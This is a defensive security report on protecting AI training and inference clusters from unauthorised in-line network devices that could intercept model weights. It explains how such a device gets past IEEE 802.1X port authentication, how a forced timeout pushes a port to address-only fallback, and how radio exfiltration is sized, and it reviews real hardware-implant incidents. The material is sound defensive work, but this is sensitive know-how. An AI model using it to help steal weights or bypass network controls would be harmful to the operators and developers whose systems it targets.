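# Securing AI compute clusters against unauthorised in-line hardware

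## What an in-line device is, and the networks of an AI cluster

An in-line device is hardware inserted into the path between two machines so that their traffic passes through it. Each machine still receives what the other sends, and the connection looks ordinary from either end, but whoever controls the device can read unencrypted traffic and, on many networks, change it. This is an old concern in network security, but it is more serious in an AI cluster because thousands of specialised chips working on a single job must exchange huge volumes of data over cables, and some of that data is the AI model itself or is nearly enough to rebuild it.

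### Model weights and who might want them

An AI model that writes text or code consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights over weeks or months. Software repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both training and inference need accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do this sort of arithmetic very fast. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory that shares a package with the chip.

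RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights as the thing to guard. Reproducing them takes the computing power, data and algorithmic work that the developer needed, whereas a thief with a copy needs only enough hardware for inference and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret anyway. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The defender's main advantage is that the weights are large, which makes them hard to steal unnoticed. RAND put the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes; a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Most copies sit in data centres, although Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

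RAND also sorted defences into five security levels, according to the attacker that each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) sets out draft requirements for that level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Much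 of the design concerns the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to protected weights.

To install an in-line device in a cluster, an attacker must get hardware into a guarded hall or into a delivery bound for it. For most purposes, the relevant security levels therefore start at SL3, the first to include insider threats.

### Links, switches and frames

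A link is a cable with a piece of equipment at each end. A switch is a box that joins many links. It reads the destination of incoming data and sends the data out of the port that leads there. On Ethernet, the usual standard for local networks, data travels over a link in units called frames. Each frame carries a source address, a destination address, the data and a short error check that lets the receiver discard frames that noise has damaged.

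The addresses are hardware addresses, more often called MAC (media access control) addresses. A manufacturer assigns one to every network port, but software can put a different one on outgoing frames, so the address on a frame does not prove which machine sent it. The error check does not protect against deliberate changes either. It involves no secret, so anyone who changes a frame can calculate a new check that matches. Without added protection, the equipment at each end of an Ethernet link cannot detect whether a frame passed through another device on the way.

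### The networks of a cluster

An AI cluster has several networks, and the model weights travel over some more than others. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, which documents its commercial DGX SuperPOD cluster, is a reasonable guide to current practice. At full size, the cluster has 512 servers with eight GPUs each. It has a compute network, a storage network and two management networks.

The compute network is a back-end fabric, a high-speed network that connects accelerators to one another. NVIDIA gives each GPU two connections of 400 gigabits per second, which makes 8,192 links from the servers, not counting links between switches. The traffic generally uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. RDMA can run over Ethernet or over InfiniBand, a separate networking technology with its own switches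 and addresses.

During training the back-end fabric mostly carries activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate results that pass from one part of the model to the next. A gradient is the set of corrections that a batch of text calls for, one per weight. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, work out how much of this reaches the network. When several copies of a model train side by side on different text, they have to combine their gradients before each update, and the gradient takes up

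$$M = P \times s$$

bytes, where $P$ is the number of weights and $s$ the bytes per value. In the common ring arrangement, each of $p$ accelerators passes pieces to its neighbour until all of them hold the total, and sends about $2\frac{p-1}{p}M$ bytes along the way. For the small model in their worked example, with a gradient of 256 megabytes and eight accelerators, that makes 448 megabytes per accelerator at every update. For a trillion weights at two bytes, $M$ alone is two terabytes. Large training runs split the model across groups of machines, so a single link carries only a share.

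Gradients are not weights, but the current weights can be computed from the previous weights and the latest gradients, because each update is a fixed calculation. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to back up models during training. In its test cluster, 12 GPU servers trained a model while the network switches copied the gradients to four ordinary servers, which kept a complete and current copy of the model without using the GPUs' memory. The test shows that the network traffic carries enough information to keep a copy current, but it is much weaker evidence that a thief could do the same. The four servers started from a copy of the model, the training machines marked the final gradients for them, and one lost gradient would have spoiled the result. A thief would need the earlier copy and an equally complete record of the gradients, without any cooperation from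 the cluster.

Reinforcement learning, an increasingly common stage of training, sends a model's weights across the network. One group of accelerators runs the model to produce answers, while another uses the scored answers to improve the model and then sends the updated weights to the first group. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that moves a trillion-weight model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds after every training step, where existing software could take tens or hundreds of seconds. Each training GPU writes its part of the weights directly into the memory of the GPUs that need it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, describes the same kind of transfer over RDMA to every GPU that serves a copy of the model. A defender therefore cannot assume that only small parts of a model cross the back-end fabric.

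The storage network links the servers to the disks. It carries training data to the servers and checkpoints back. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole training state, including the weights, from which a run can restart after a failure. Failures are frequent. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite 419 of them in Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, and an interval of 30 minutes between checkpoints in Meta's earlier work. An inference server also usually loads the weights from storage when it starts. Complete copies of the model therefore cross this network routinely. NVIDIA's design calls for more than 40 gigabytes per second for each server. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that runs on open Ethernet equipment and has a physically and logically separate storage network, so that saving checkpoints does not hold up the accelerators.

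The network that connects a cluster to users, administrators and the outside world is usually called the front-end network. In NVIDIA's layout, this is the in-band management network, which connects the job-scheduling software, gives users access to the cluster, and links it to a slower tier of storage and to outside code repositories and data sources. The front-end network can also carry model weights. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that rented inference machines, even in the same building as the training cluster, may be reachable only over this slower network, so its reinforcement learning system uses it to send them new weights. Each training server holds a full copy of the weights, and each inference machine receives them from one server, so the whole model can pass over a single server's front-end connection.

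The other management network, which is out-of-band, connects the management ports of servers, switches, storage and even power units. A server's management port connects to a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or change its settings while the main system is off. Someone who could alter the commands on this network would have a route to machines that hold weights, even though the weights themselves don't need to travel over it.

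These networks can share physical equipment. NVIDIA runs both management networks over the same switches and separates them with VXLAN, which wraps and labels traffic. Supermicro, a server maker, describes a configuration in which storage and in-band management share one network. VXLAN labels stop a machine on one network from reaching another, but they don't encrypt the traffic. An in-line device on a shared cable would handle the traffic of every network that uses that cable.

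Some training also spans several sites, which puts gradients and sometimes weights on cables the developer does not own. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), highlights Guo and Tomlinson's warning that attackers can intercept traffic on the connections between data centres, or place themselves in the middle.

### Where the definition draws its lines

In the definition of an in-line device, a path is a single link between two machines, each of which may be a server, a storage system or a switch. A switch is therefore not an in-line device, even though traffic between two servers goes through it, because it is the intended end of every link plugged into it. Traffic passes through a piece of hardware if frames reach the far end of the link only because the hardware sends them on. A useful test is whether the hardware could hold back one chosen frame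 and let the next one through. An in-line device may be authorised or unauthorised, and only the unauthorised kind is a threat in itself.

Drawn this way, the term leaves out some close relatives, and they call for different defences.

A rogue machine plugged into a spare port shows up at the switch as an additional machine. Port-based access control (IEEE 802.1X) is meant to keep it out by opening a port only after the attached machine has authenticated. An in-line device needs no port of its own because it sits on a link that the switch has already opened for a legitimate machine.

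A passive tap only copies the signal. An optical splitter, for example, diverts part of the light in a fibre to a second fibre while the rest continues to its destination. A splitter is physically in the path, so people often call it in-line, but it does not count as in-line here because it cannot pick out a frame and stop it. A passive tap threatens only secrecy, and encrypting the contents removes most of that threat. To defend against an in-line device, the two ends also need a way to detect frames that it has changed or added.

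A malicious circuit inside a chip is part of one machine rather than a device between two, so nobody can unplug it or find it by inspecting cables. An interposer is a middle case. It sits between components inside a server, such as a memory module and its socket. It works on the same principle as an in-line device on a cable, but the defences are different enough to need separate treatment.

An attacker can also take over the software of an approved switch or firewall. The compromised equipment can do nearly everything an in-line device can, but a physical search finds nothing out of place because the equipment belongs there. Defenders have to check what it is running instead.

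### Four awkward cases

Monitoring taps that the owner installs can be passive or in-line. A splitter that feeds a security team's recorder is a passive tap, while a unit that receives each frame, inspects it and sends it on is an authorised in-line device. Some protective equipment is also in-line. For example, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryptors in line, from different suppliers, on network connections between SL5 facilities. An approved unit still has to appear in the inventory, because an inspector who finds a box on a cable needs to know whether it should be there.

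A remote keyboard-and-screen switch (often called a KVM switch) lets an administrator operate a server from another room. It plugs into the server's keyboard and video sockets and has its own network connection. Traffic between the server and other machines does not go through it, so it is not an in-line device. It would be one if the server's network cable also ran through it. An unauthorised switch is still dangerous because its owner can type commands as if standing at the server, and it belongs in the same category as rogue machines.

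Network cards with their own processors are harder to classify. Supermicro lists eight NVIDIA BlueField-3 network cards for the accelerators in a single AI server, plus a BlueField-3 data processing unit for storage and management. Every frame entering or leaving the server passes through one of these devices, whose processors could in principle drop or rewrite it. But the card is part of the server and the endpoint of the link, and on Ethernet the frames carry its address. A card whose software an attacker controls is therefore a compromised approved device rather than an in-line device, and a card swapped during delivery is a supply-chain problem. The distinction is thin, because a hostile card can do the same things to the GPU's data as a hostile in-line device, and encryption that starts and ends on the card doesn't protect against it.

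The last case is the pluggable optical module, the finger-sized part that fits into a port and turns electrical signals into light. Ordinary modules contain electronics that clean up and resend the signal, but they handle it as a stream of bits and do not recognise frames, so for these purposes they are part of the cable. A module with a processor that can recognise frames and act on them is an in-line device, authorised or not, because it passes the test, sits between the two ends of the link and is not the addressee of the traffic. A search for extra boxes on cables will not find such a module, so somebody has to compare the installed module with the one on the purchase order.

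### What such a device can do

An in-line device has some abilities because it sits on the link. Others depend on the traffic and how the operator has protected it.

- To read, it needs traffic in the clear. If the two ends encrypt, the contents are out of reach, though the size and timing of what passes usually remain visible. Training traffic is regular enough for that to reveal something: Avesani and colleagues describe it as repetitive, with short bursts that can approach the full speed of the link and pauses while the accelerators compute.
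- To store what it reads, it needs memory, and a fast link fills memory quickly. At 400 gigabits per second a terabyte goes by in 20 seconds. A device that cannot keep everything has to select, and to select it must make sense of the traffic.
- To add frames, it needs the receiving end to accept them. On an unprotected Ethernet link a plausible source address and a correct error check are enough for the link itself, though software further up may demand more.
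- To alter frames, it needs the same, and it must also satisfy any checks that the higher layers make on their own data. RDMA raises the stakes, because what arrives goes into memory without the receiving processor handling it.
- To delay or drop frames, it needs nothing but its position, and encryption does not prevent it. The effect can spread well beyond one cable, since accelerators that must combine their gradients all wait for the slowest.
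- To send data out, it needs a channel. It can try to use the cluster's own network, where its traffic has to get past whatever limits the operator has set on the way to the outside. Or it can carry a radio, which needs power, a signal that escapes the building and a receiver within range.

Getting the data out is usually the bottleneck for someone who wants the weights. A back-end link moves 50 gigabytes per second. A radio link running continuously at 100 megabits per second would need more than an hour to send that much, and about 44 hours to send a two-terabyte model. A password or an encryption key is far smaller and would take a fraction of a second.

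## How port-based access control works and why an in-line device gets through

Port-based access control under IEEE 802.1X works well against a stranger who plugs a laptop into a spare socket. It doesn't stop an in-line device, because it checks the machine at the end of the cable and nothing in between.

### From a closed port to an open one

In port-based access control, a machine (the supplicant) requests access through a switch (the authenticator), and an authentication server decides whether to grant it. The standard (IEEE, 2020) allows a switch to act as its own authentication server, but most networks keep the server separate so that administrators can manage everyone's credentials in one place.

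Each physical port on the switch works as two logical ports. The uncontrolled port is always open, but it leads only to the switch's own software, including the part that handles authentication. The controlled port leads to the rest of the network, and it starts closed. Admission then goes through these steps:

1. Someone connects the machine and the link comes up. The switch asks the machine to identify itself, or the machine starts the exchange without waiting.
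2. The machine replies using the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), a common format that can carry many different methods of proving identity. The switch repackages the messages and passes them to the authentication server, typically over a protocol called RADIUS.
3. The machine and the server prove their identities to each other. In EAP-TLS, a strong and common method, each side presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a name to a public key, and shows that it holds the matching private key. The private keys never cross the network.
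4. The server tells the switch to accept or refuse the machine. It can attach conditions, such as which virtual network (VLAN) the machine may join.
5. If the answer is yes, the switch opens the controlled port.
6. The port stays open until the link goes down, the machine logs off, a later check fails or a timer runs out.

Once the port is open, the standard requires no further checking of ordinary traffic. IEEE specifies that every frame arriving from the link passes to the controlled port "without omission or duplication", and that the mechanism never needs to discard any.

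The switch can require the machine to prove its identity again at intervals. In the 2020 edition's configuration model, this re-authentication is off by default, and the default interval if an operator turns it on is 3,600 seconds. One reason IEEE gives for re-authentication is that, where the credentials belong to a person, the network may need to check that the person hasn't logged off.

### The assumption about the link

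Opening the port makes sense only if this argument holds:

- The machine at the end of the link has proved its identity.
- No other equipment is on the link.
- Therefore every frame that arrives on the port comes from that machine.

The authentication exchange gives good evidence that the machine is genuine, but none that it is the only device on the link. For a computer joining a network over an unencrypted cable, the IEEE standard assumes that the connection serves just one system and that the user or administrator can independently confirm the link's physical security, "probably by visual inspection". IEEE considers no further protocol necessary where the link is physically secure. It adds that intrusion on the link is more often a principal threat, in which case the two ends need keys to protect each frame.

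An in-line device forwards the authentication messages in both directions without changing them. The certificates are genuine, so the server correctly accepts the machine, and the switch opens the port to whatever arrives on the cable. The device can then add its own frames with the machine's source address. Nothing in a frame connects it to the authentication exchange that opened the port, so the switch cannot distinguish the device's frames from the machine's.

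The device does not have to break any cryptography or exploit a software bug. Every component follows the standard, so a software update to the switch will not fix the problem.

### Why stronger certificates and more frequent checks do not help

Stronger proof of a machine's identity does not keep out an in-line device. The device does not need to impersonate anyone during the exchange, because the real machine is present and answers with its real key. An operator might replace passwords with certificates, lengthen the keys, or keep each private key in a chip that never releases it. These measures help against someone who wants to impersonate the machine, but here they only add confidence that the real machine is answering.

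Mutual authentication, in which the network also proves its identity to the machine, has the same limit. It stops an attacker from posing as the network, but when an in-line device is on the cable, the machine and the network are both genuine and correctly recognise each other through the device.

Re-authentication doesn't stop the attack either, as Steve Riley, who then worked on security at Microsoft, pointed out in *Mitigating the Threats of Rogue Machines* in 2005. By default, the machine re-authenticates once an hour. If an operator raised that to once a minute, the in-line device would forward each exchange, authentication would succeed, and the port would still accept any traffic that arrived between exchanges.

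More frequent checks do help when the genuine machine is removed. The switch's link ends at the in-line device, so it can stay up even after the machine has gone. *Identity-Based Networking Services*, a guide from the network-equipment maker Cisco, describes a similar problem with machines connected through a hub, a simple box that repeats every signal to all its sockets. Unplugging a machine from the hub doesn't bring down the switch's link, so the session typically ends only when an inactivity timer expires. Re-authentication would close the port sooner because the absent machine could not respond, so the in-line device would keep its access only while the genuine machine stayed connected.

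The design does not connect the exchange to the frames that follow it. EAP-TLS could provide that connection, because by the end of the exchange the machine and the server share a fresh secret that nobody on the cable can work out from the messages. An ordinary wired port does not use this secret. Wireless networks use such a secret to protect their traffic, which is why Riley considered them safe from this attack. Dynamic WEP, the wireless encryption he had in mind, was broken long ago, but the reasoning applies to its successors.

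### How the weakness came to light

IEEE published the first edition of 802.1X in 2001. Early the next year, Mishra and Arbaugh reported two attacks they had tested in operation, in *An Initial Security Analysis of the IEEE 802.1X Standard* (2002). In the first, session hijacking, an attacker takes over a connection after the genuine user has authenticated. In the second, a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker relays traffic between two parties who believe they are talking directly. Mishra and Arbaugh concluded that the combination of 802.1X and the wireless standard 802.11 was not secure enough and would need significant changes to become so. Their analysis concerned wireless networks, so it's a stretch to credit them with the finding about cables. Session hijacking is similar to the in-line attack, though, because the network accepts one party's traffic after a different party has authenticated.

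Microsoft's *Don’t rely upon 802.1X to secure your wired networks!* (November 2004) reported on a conference session in which Riley argued that 802.1X would solve fewer problems on wired networks than people thought. The standard doesn't authenticate each packet, so anyone with physical access could put a hub between the switch and a legitimate computer and attach a second computer to the hub. Riley credited the discovery to Svyatoslav Pidgorny, an outside security specialist, and said he had doubted the attack until he saw it work. His first published verdict, in Microsoft's *August article* (2005), was that the problem made 802.1X "essentially useless" for keeping rogue machines off wired networks.

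After readers objected, Riley revised the article to say that 802.1X works very well for its original purpose of admitting only authenticated computers, but is insufficient by itself against rogue machines. He also called the attack a bit esoteric because it requires physical access, but noted that it was trivially easy for someone already inside the building and within reach of a network socket. This milder verdict seems fairer. Microsoft's Windows Server team acknowledged the weakness in *802.1x Authentication for Wired Networks* (November 2005), describing it as an assumption that all traffic after authentication is legitimate.

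The hub in these accounts repeats every signal and cannot hold back a chosen frame, so it is not strictly an in-line device. The intruder's computer and the genuine one shared an address, so both received every reply. If the intruder tried to open a TCP connection, the kind that most applications use, the genuine computer received an answer to a request it had never made and cancelled the connection. Only simpler protocols, which don't set up a connection first, worked dependably. Defenders could not rely on this limit, however, because Riley described a common configuration in which the genuine computer doesn't cancel the connection.

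In *A Bridge Too Far*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, Duckwall (2011) replaced the hub with a bridge, a true in-line device that receives each frame and sends it on. Because the bridge controls what reaches each side, it can prevent the clash between two computers with one address. Duckwall offered to show how a rogue machine could use an existing authorised connection, how someone could operate it remotely, and how to automate the arrangement. He calls the bridge undetectable in the talk's abstract, but this is his own claim and not a measured result.

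His intended audience was penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission. By 2011, working professionals could get past 802.1X on a wired connection without a state's resources. An attacker's main difficulty at a guarded AI cluster is getting the hardware to the cable.

### What the 2010 and 2020 editions changed

Before 2010, according to Cisco, the standard had no mechanism to protect traffic after authentication. The 2010 edition added a way for the two ends of a link to derive keys from the result of authentication for use in MACsec, the standard that authenticates, and usually encrypts, every frame on a link. It also required mutual authentication. In the current text, IEEE justifies using MACsec on a computer's network cable by citing the "many opportunities for an attacker to insert additional equipment" into a supposedly secure connection without the user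 noticing, which is the problem Riley had described. DEF CON's *Bypassing Port-Security In 2018* (2018), a talk whose full title refers to defeating MACsec, acknowledges that MACsec stops the bridge-based attacks of Riley and Duckwall.

But MACsec is optional. The standard still supports unencrypted operation for links that the operator considers physically secure, and the key-agreement feature that MACsec relies on is off by default in the 2020 configuration model.

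The 2020 edition made no comparable change. It combined the 2010 text with two amendments. The 2014 amendment supported longer frame counters in MACsec and let equipment briefly suspend key agreement during a software upgrade, and the 2018 amendment added the configuration model. A switch can therefore conform to the 2020 edition and still accept frames from an in-line device. Buyers and auditors learn little from the edition's year and should ask whether MACsec is running on the link.

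### Partial remedies

Operators who have 802.1X without MACsec can add other checks. They vary a good deal in what they catch.

Address limits are the most common safeguard. Cisco describes switches that remember the authenticated machine's source address and filter traffic by it, so that other machines on the link cannot send. This stops careless additions, such as a hub with an extra computer using its own address, but Cisco acknowledges that it fails against a device that copies the genuine address. It is also weaker where several machines share a port. IEEE describes unencrypted sharing of this kind as widely deployed and says it does not meet the standard's security requirements.

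An alarm when a link drops is more promising. Fitting a device into a working cable normally means unplugging it, and a switch closes the port when it loses the link. When the link returns, the genuine machine authenticates again and traffic resumes, but the event leaves a record. IEEE's configuration model has a field for why each session ended, and loss of the link is one of the possible values. Such records mean little on an office network, where people unplug laptops all day. Cluster links should stay up for long periods, so an operator can reasonably expect every drop to match a maintenance order.

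Link-drop alarms would be hard to follow up because there would be so many. NVIDIA's full-size design has 8,192 links from its servers to the back-end fabric alone. If each dropped just once a year, staff would have about 22 events a day to explain, most of them caused by loose connectors and failing optical modules. An alarm also can't detect hardware that was already in place when the link first came up. Monitoring both ends helps, because a device in the middle splits one cable run into two separate links. A drop that the server records but the switch does not would warrant an immediate inspection.

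#### Detection by traffic behaviour

Monitoring software can also learn how a machine normally behaves and flag departures. Frames that an in-line device adds may carry the server's address, but the software can still flag an unusual destination, because a server in a cluster communicates with a fairly fixed set of systems (the other accelerators in its job, the storage and the scheduling software). A connection from that server's address to another server's management port would stand out much more than the same connection from an administrator's laptop. Training traffic is also repetitive, according to Avesani and colleagues, so it gives the software a steadier baseline than office traffic would.

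Counting frames is a more direct test. In IEEE's configuration model, the switch counts the frames it receives in each authenticated session, and a server's network card can normally report how many it has sent. On a link that nobody has tampered with, the two counts should match, apart from damaged frames and some control messages. A higher count at the switch would suggest that something had added frames, and a lower count would suggest that something had dropped them. The server has to send its count to the monitoring system in a way that the in-line device can't alter, for example over an encrypted connection.

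Neither method works well against a device that only reads, because it forwards everything it receives and the destinations and totals stay the same. The delay it adds may be detectable, however. A device that receives a whole frame before forwarding it must delay that frame by at least the time the frame takes to arrive. For a 4,096-byte frame at 400 gigabits per second, that is about 82 nanoseconds, roughly the delay added by 17 metres of fibre. Queues inside switches can vary delivery times by far more than that, so an operator would have to measure a single link with precise clocks and compare the result with an earlier measurement of the same link. All of this follows from how the protocols work, and a working cluster might be much noisier.

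#### Narrow access rules

Access rules limit what a device can reach if it gets through. The authentication server can send restrictions along with its approval, and the switch applies them to all traffic on the port. A device that uses a GPU server's address then gets only that server's permissions. An operator can use these rules to block access to anything a GPU server never needs to reach, such as the internet or the management ports of its neighbours.

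Access rules help less in a cluster, because a server that trains or runs a model needs to reach the storage that holds the weights. The rules also don't stop the device from reading the server's own traffic as it passes through, and some of that traffic may be more valuable than anything the device could request.

### Machines that cannot authenticate

Some equipment can't use 802.1X. Riley's examples were printers, network storage and an old PC running one essential program. In a data centre, such equipment might include power units, environmental sensors and older management controllers.

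A common solution is MAC authentication bypass. The switch reads the source address of the frames that a machine sends, passes it to the authentication server, and opens the port if the address is on an approved list. An attacker can read the address from any frame the machine sends, and often from a label on the case. Any machine that uses a listed address can then get in wherever the exception applies. This gives up even the protection that 802.1X provides well, which is that the genuine machine must be present to authenticate.

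The bypass can also weaken ports whose machines can authenticate. Cisco mentions ports set to fall back to it when 802.1X fails or times out. An in-line device can force a timeout by dropping frames, and the switch would then check only an address. Operators can avoid this by allowing the bypass only on ports that need it.

Those ports should also give access to very little of the network. IEEE describes two ways to connect equipment that has not authenticated. The operator can confine its traffic to a separate VLAN, or the switch can relay only a small set of harmless frames, almost all of them sent to the equipment, not from it. IEEE considers any such connection undesirable within the infrastructure of a secured network. An address-only exception on a cluster's management network is therefore serious, because a power unit with broad access could give an intruder a route to the controllers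 that restart and reconfigure servers.

### What the device still lacks

An in-line device that can send frames onto the network does not automatically gain access to the machines on it. The device lacks the genuine machine's private key and session keys, so encrypted traffic between a server and a storage system stays protected. It also lacks the passwords or certificates that other systems may require before answering a request.

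Riley relied on this distinction in 2005 when he recommended IPsec, which authenticates individual packets between two computers. He explained that 802.1X keeps a rogue machine off the network, whereas with IPsec the machine can still obtain an address and send traffic across the local network, but computers that require IPsec will reject its traffic. Microsoft used IPsec this way on its own corporate network, and Riley reported that some customers had begun to deploy both protocols together.

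The protection covers only traffic that uses it. Some storage systems grant access based on the network address of the request, which an in-line device can copy. Ordinary RDMA controls access to a region of memory with a short key, but the key crosses the link unencrypted along with the data. On a back-end fabric that works this way, an open port gives an intruder much of what they need.

### Whether AI clusters use 802.1X

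It is unclear how many AI clusters use 802.1X. The design of the standard does narrow down where it could be useful.

802.1X applies to networks in the IEEE 802 family, which includes Ethernet and Wi-Fi but not InfiniBand. A cluster with an InfiniBand back-end fabric can't use 802.1X there and has to rely on whatever controls InfiniBand and its management software provide.

An operator could turn on port-based access control on an Ethernet back-end fabric or storage network, though the case for doing so is weaker than in an office. IEEE treats unencrypted links inside a network's infrastructure separately from the cables that connect people's computers. For some of these links, it describes the main danger as wiring mistakes, for example where fibres run through patch panels that many customers share. For others, it reasons that an attack on the cable would cost a lot and gain little, because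 sensitive data will be encrypted end to end. That reasoning doesn't hold on a fabric that carries unencrypted gradients or weights. IEEE also expects infrastructure links to run for years without interruption, which makes it hard to justify relying on an authentication server whose failure could leave thousands of accelerators idle.

Operators often install software on large numbers of servers by having each one start up over the network. Riley warned that requiring 802.1X would make this impossible, since a server would have to authenticate before it had loaded the software that authenticates it. He suggested setting up new machines on an isolated network segment exempt from 802.1X. He was writing about the Windows networks of 2005, and newer equipment may handle the problem better, but any such exemption needs as much care as an address-only exception.

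The front-end network and the out-of-band management network are more plausible places for 802.1X. Administrators connect to them, contractors may plug in laptops, and they are likely to have spare sockets that an unknown machine could use. The management network also has the most equipment that may be unable to authenticate, so address-only exceptions are most likely to build up there.

An operator who finds 802.1X switched off on an Ethernet back-end fabric should look first at the unused switch ports, since any machine could connect to one that is active. On links already in use, turning on 802.1X would do very little against an in-line device unless the operator also used the keys from 802.1X authentication to run MACsec.

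## Known cases of hidden hardware and the argument about AI clusters

Investigators have found unauthorised hardware on the networks of a space laboratory and several banks, and leaked documents describe a spy agency tampering with equipment on its way to customers. The laboratory and the banks had extra machines on their networks, which port-based access control is meant to keep out, and the spy agency altered the customers' own equipment, so none of these cases involved an in-line device. They are still useful evidence of how people get hardware into protected places and what they do with it afterwards.

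### The Raspberry Pi at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

In April 2018 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre, discovered that an intruder had been using an outside user's account on the network that supports its space missions. The intruder had been there for about ten months. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019), the attack involved an unauthorised Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, on the network. The intruder reached two of JPL's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes of data from 23 files, two of which held export-controlled information about a Mars mission. NASA temporarily disconnected several spaceflight systems because it could no longer be sure of the data from the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft.

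The inspector general wrote that the hacker got in "by targeting" the Raspberry Pi. This wording suggests that the computer was already there, perhaps because an employee had plugged it in for convenience, and that the hacker found it from outside. If so, no adversary hid hardware at JPL. The investigation was still open when the audit came out.

The audit is better evidence of how an unauthorised machine can go unnoticed. JPL had 26,714 computer systems and required staff to register every device that could connect to the network. The NASA Office of Inspector General checked 13 systems against JPL's records and found four missing from the register of applications that outsiders could reach. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible for these systems kept their own spreadsheets and updated the official database from time to time. One said that he didn't regularly enter new devices because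 the update function sometimes failed and he later forgot. An in-line device would be harder to find through such a register, because it doesn't have to appear on the network as a machine.

### Devices inside banks

The clearest cases of criminals planting hardware come from Eastern Europe. *DarkVishnya* (2018), from the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes thefts from at least eight banks in 2017 and 2018, with losses in the tens of millions of dollars. In each case, someone smuggled a device into a company building and connected it to the local network.

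Kaspersky found that the intruders posed as couriers or job applicants and sometimes connected their devices to a socket in a meeting room. Some entered a head office and others a regional office, occasionally in another country. The devices were cheap laptops, Raspberry Pis or small USB gadgets, and the criminals controlled them over the mobile phone network. They used the devices to look for computers that made payments, then logged in to those computers and installed software to keep their access. Kaspersky doesn't report how long the devices stayed in place.

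All of these were extra machines. Kaspersky counted only the banks that had asked it to investigate, so the count of eight is a minimum and doesn't show how common the method was. ITWeb quotes Sergey Golovanov, a Kaspersky security expert, as calling such cases rare, though he had seen similar attacks in other regions, including Latin America.

*UNC2891* (2025), by the Singaporean security company Group-IB, describes a later case at a bank in Indonesia. The bank's security staff found a Raspberry Pi plugged into a network switch behind a cash machine. The device had probably been there for about five months, since it first tried to connect on 4 February 2024 and Group-IB joined the investigation in July. Its 4G modem let the criminal group known as UNC2891 control it without going through the bank's firewalls.

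Nobody has publicly explained how the device got there, and The Hacker News (2025), reporting on what appears to be the same case, wrote that investigators did not know how the group had obtained physical access. The group usually aimed to tamper with the server that handles cash-machine transactions and make fraudulent withdrawals, but the bank and its investigators stopped the group before it did serious damage. Unplugging the Raspberry Pi did not end the intrusion, because by then the group had a hidden way in through the bank's mail server.

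Kaspersky's account of small computers with mobile modems inside banks seven years earlier seems to contradict Group-IB's claim that the tactic is unprecedented. Group-IB also found that the bank's network automatically gave the Raspberry Pi three different network addresses, which suggests that the switch did not authenticate it. 802.1X could well have kept the device out, unless the port was set to accept devices by hardware address alone.

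### Intercepted deliveries

The best evidence of a state tampering with hardware concerns the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from a top-secret NSA staff newsletter, became public in May 2014. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, took them to a secret location and installed implants that would later contact the agency. An archive's summary of the article names the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment as one target.

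Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a fuller version of the document. It describes one case in which an implant contacted the agency after several months, and the agency used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network around it. The implants were inside equipment the customer had bought and expected to receive, so this equipment counts as compromised approved machines rather than in-line devices.

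This was a continuing programme. A leaked slide quoted in Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA Intercepting Its Hardware* describes intercepting shipments as one of the "most productive operations" of the NSA unit responsible. In another case, described in a brief from the NSA (2013), the agency learned of plans for a classified internet-telephone network, and a joint team overseas used that information to intercept a shipment. An agency would have little reason to invent the whole programme when writing for its own staff, though it may exaggerate its successes.

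A leaked photograph showed agency staff opening a box with Cisco's logo. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and Schneier reported that the company began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder. Cisco said in its *Customer Recommendations* that the 2010 document contained no information about specific Cisco products. So the documents are good evidence of interception, but customers can't use them to tell whether a particular router was affected.

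US officials feared that others would do the same to the US. The Intercept (2019) quotes a classified Pentagon strategy from 2011, which warned that American reliance on foreign factories gave adversaries chances to tamper with products at every stage from design to disposal. A 2009 intelligence estimate expressed "high confidence" that the potential for lasting, hidden tampering had grown. Both documents assess opportunities for tampering, so they don't count as further incidents.

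### Bloomberg's disputed story

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server circuit boards while subcontractors in China were making the boards. According to the story, the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Such a chip would sit inside the server, so it would resemble an interposer more than a device on a network cable.

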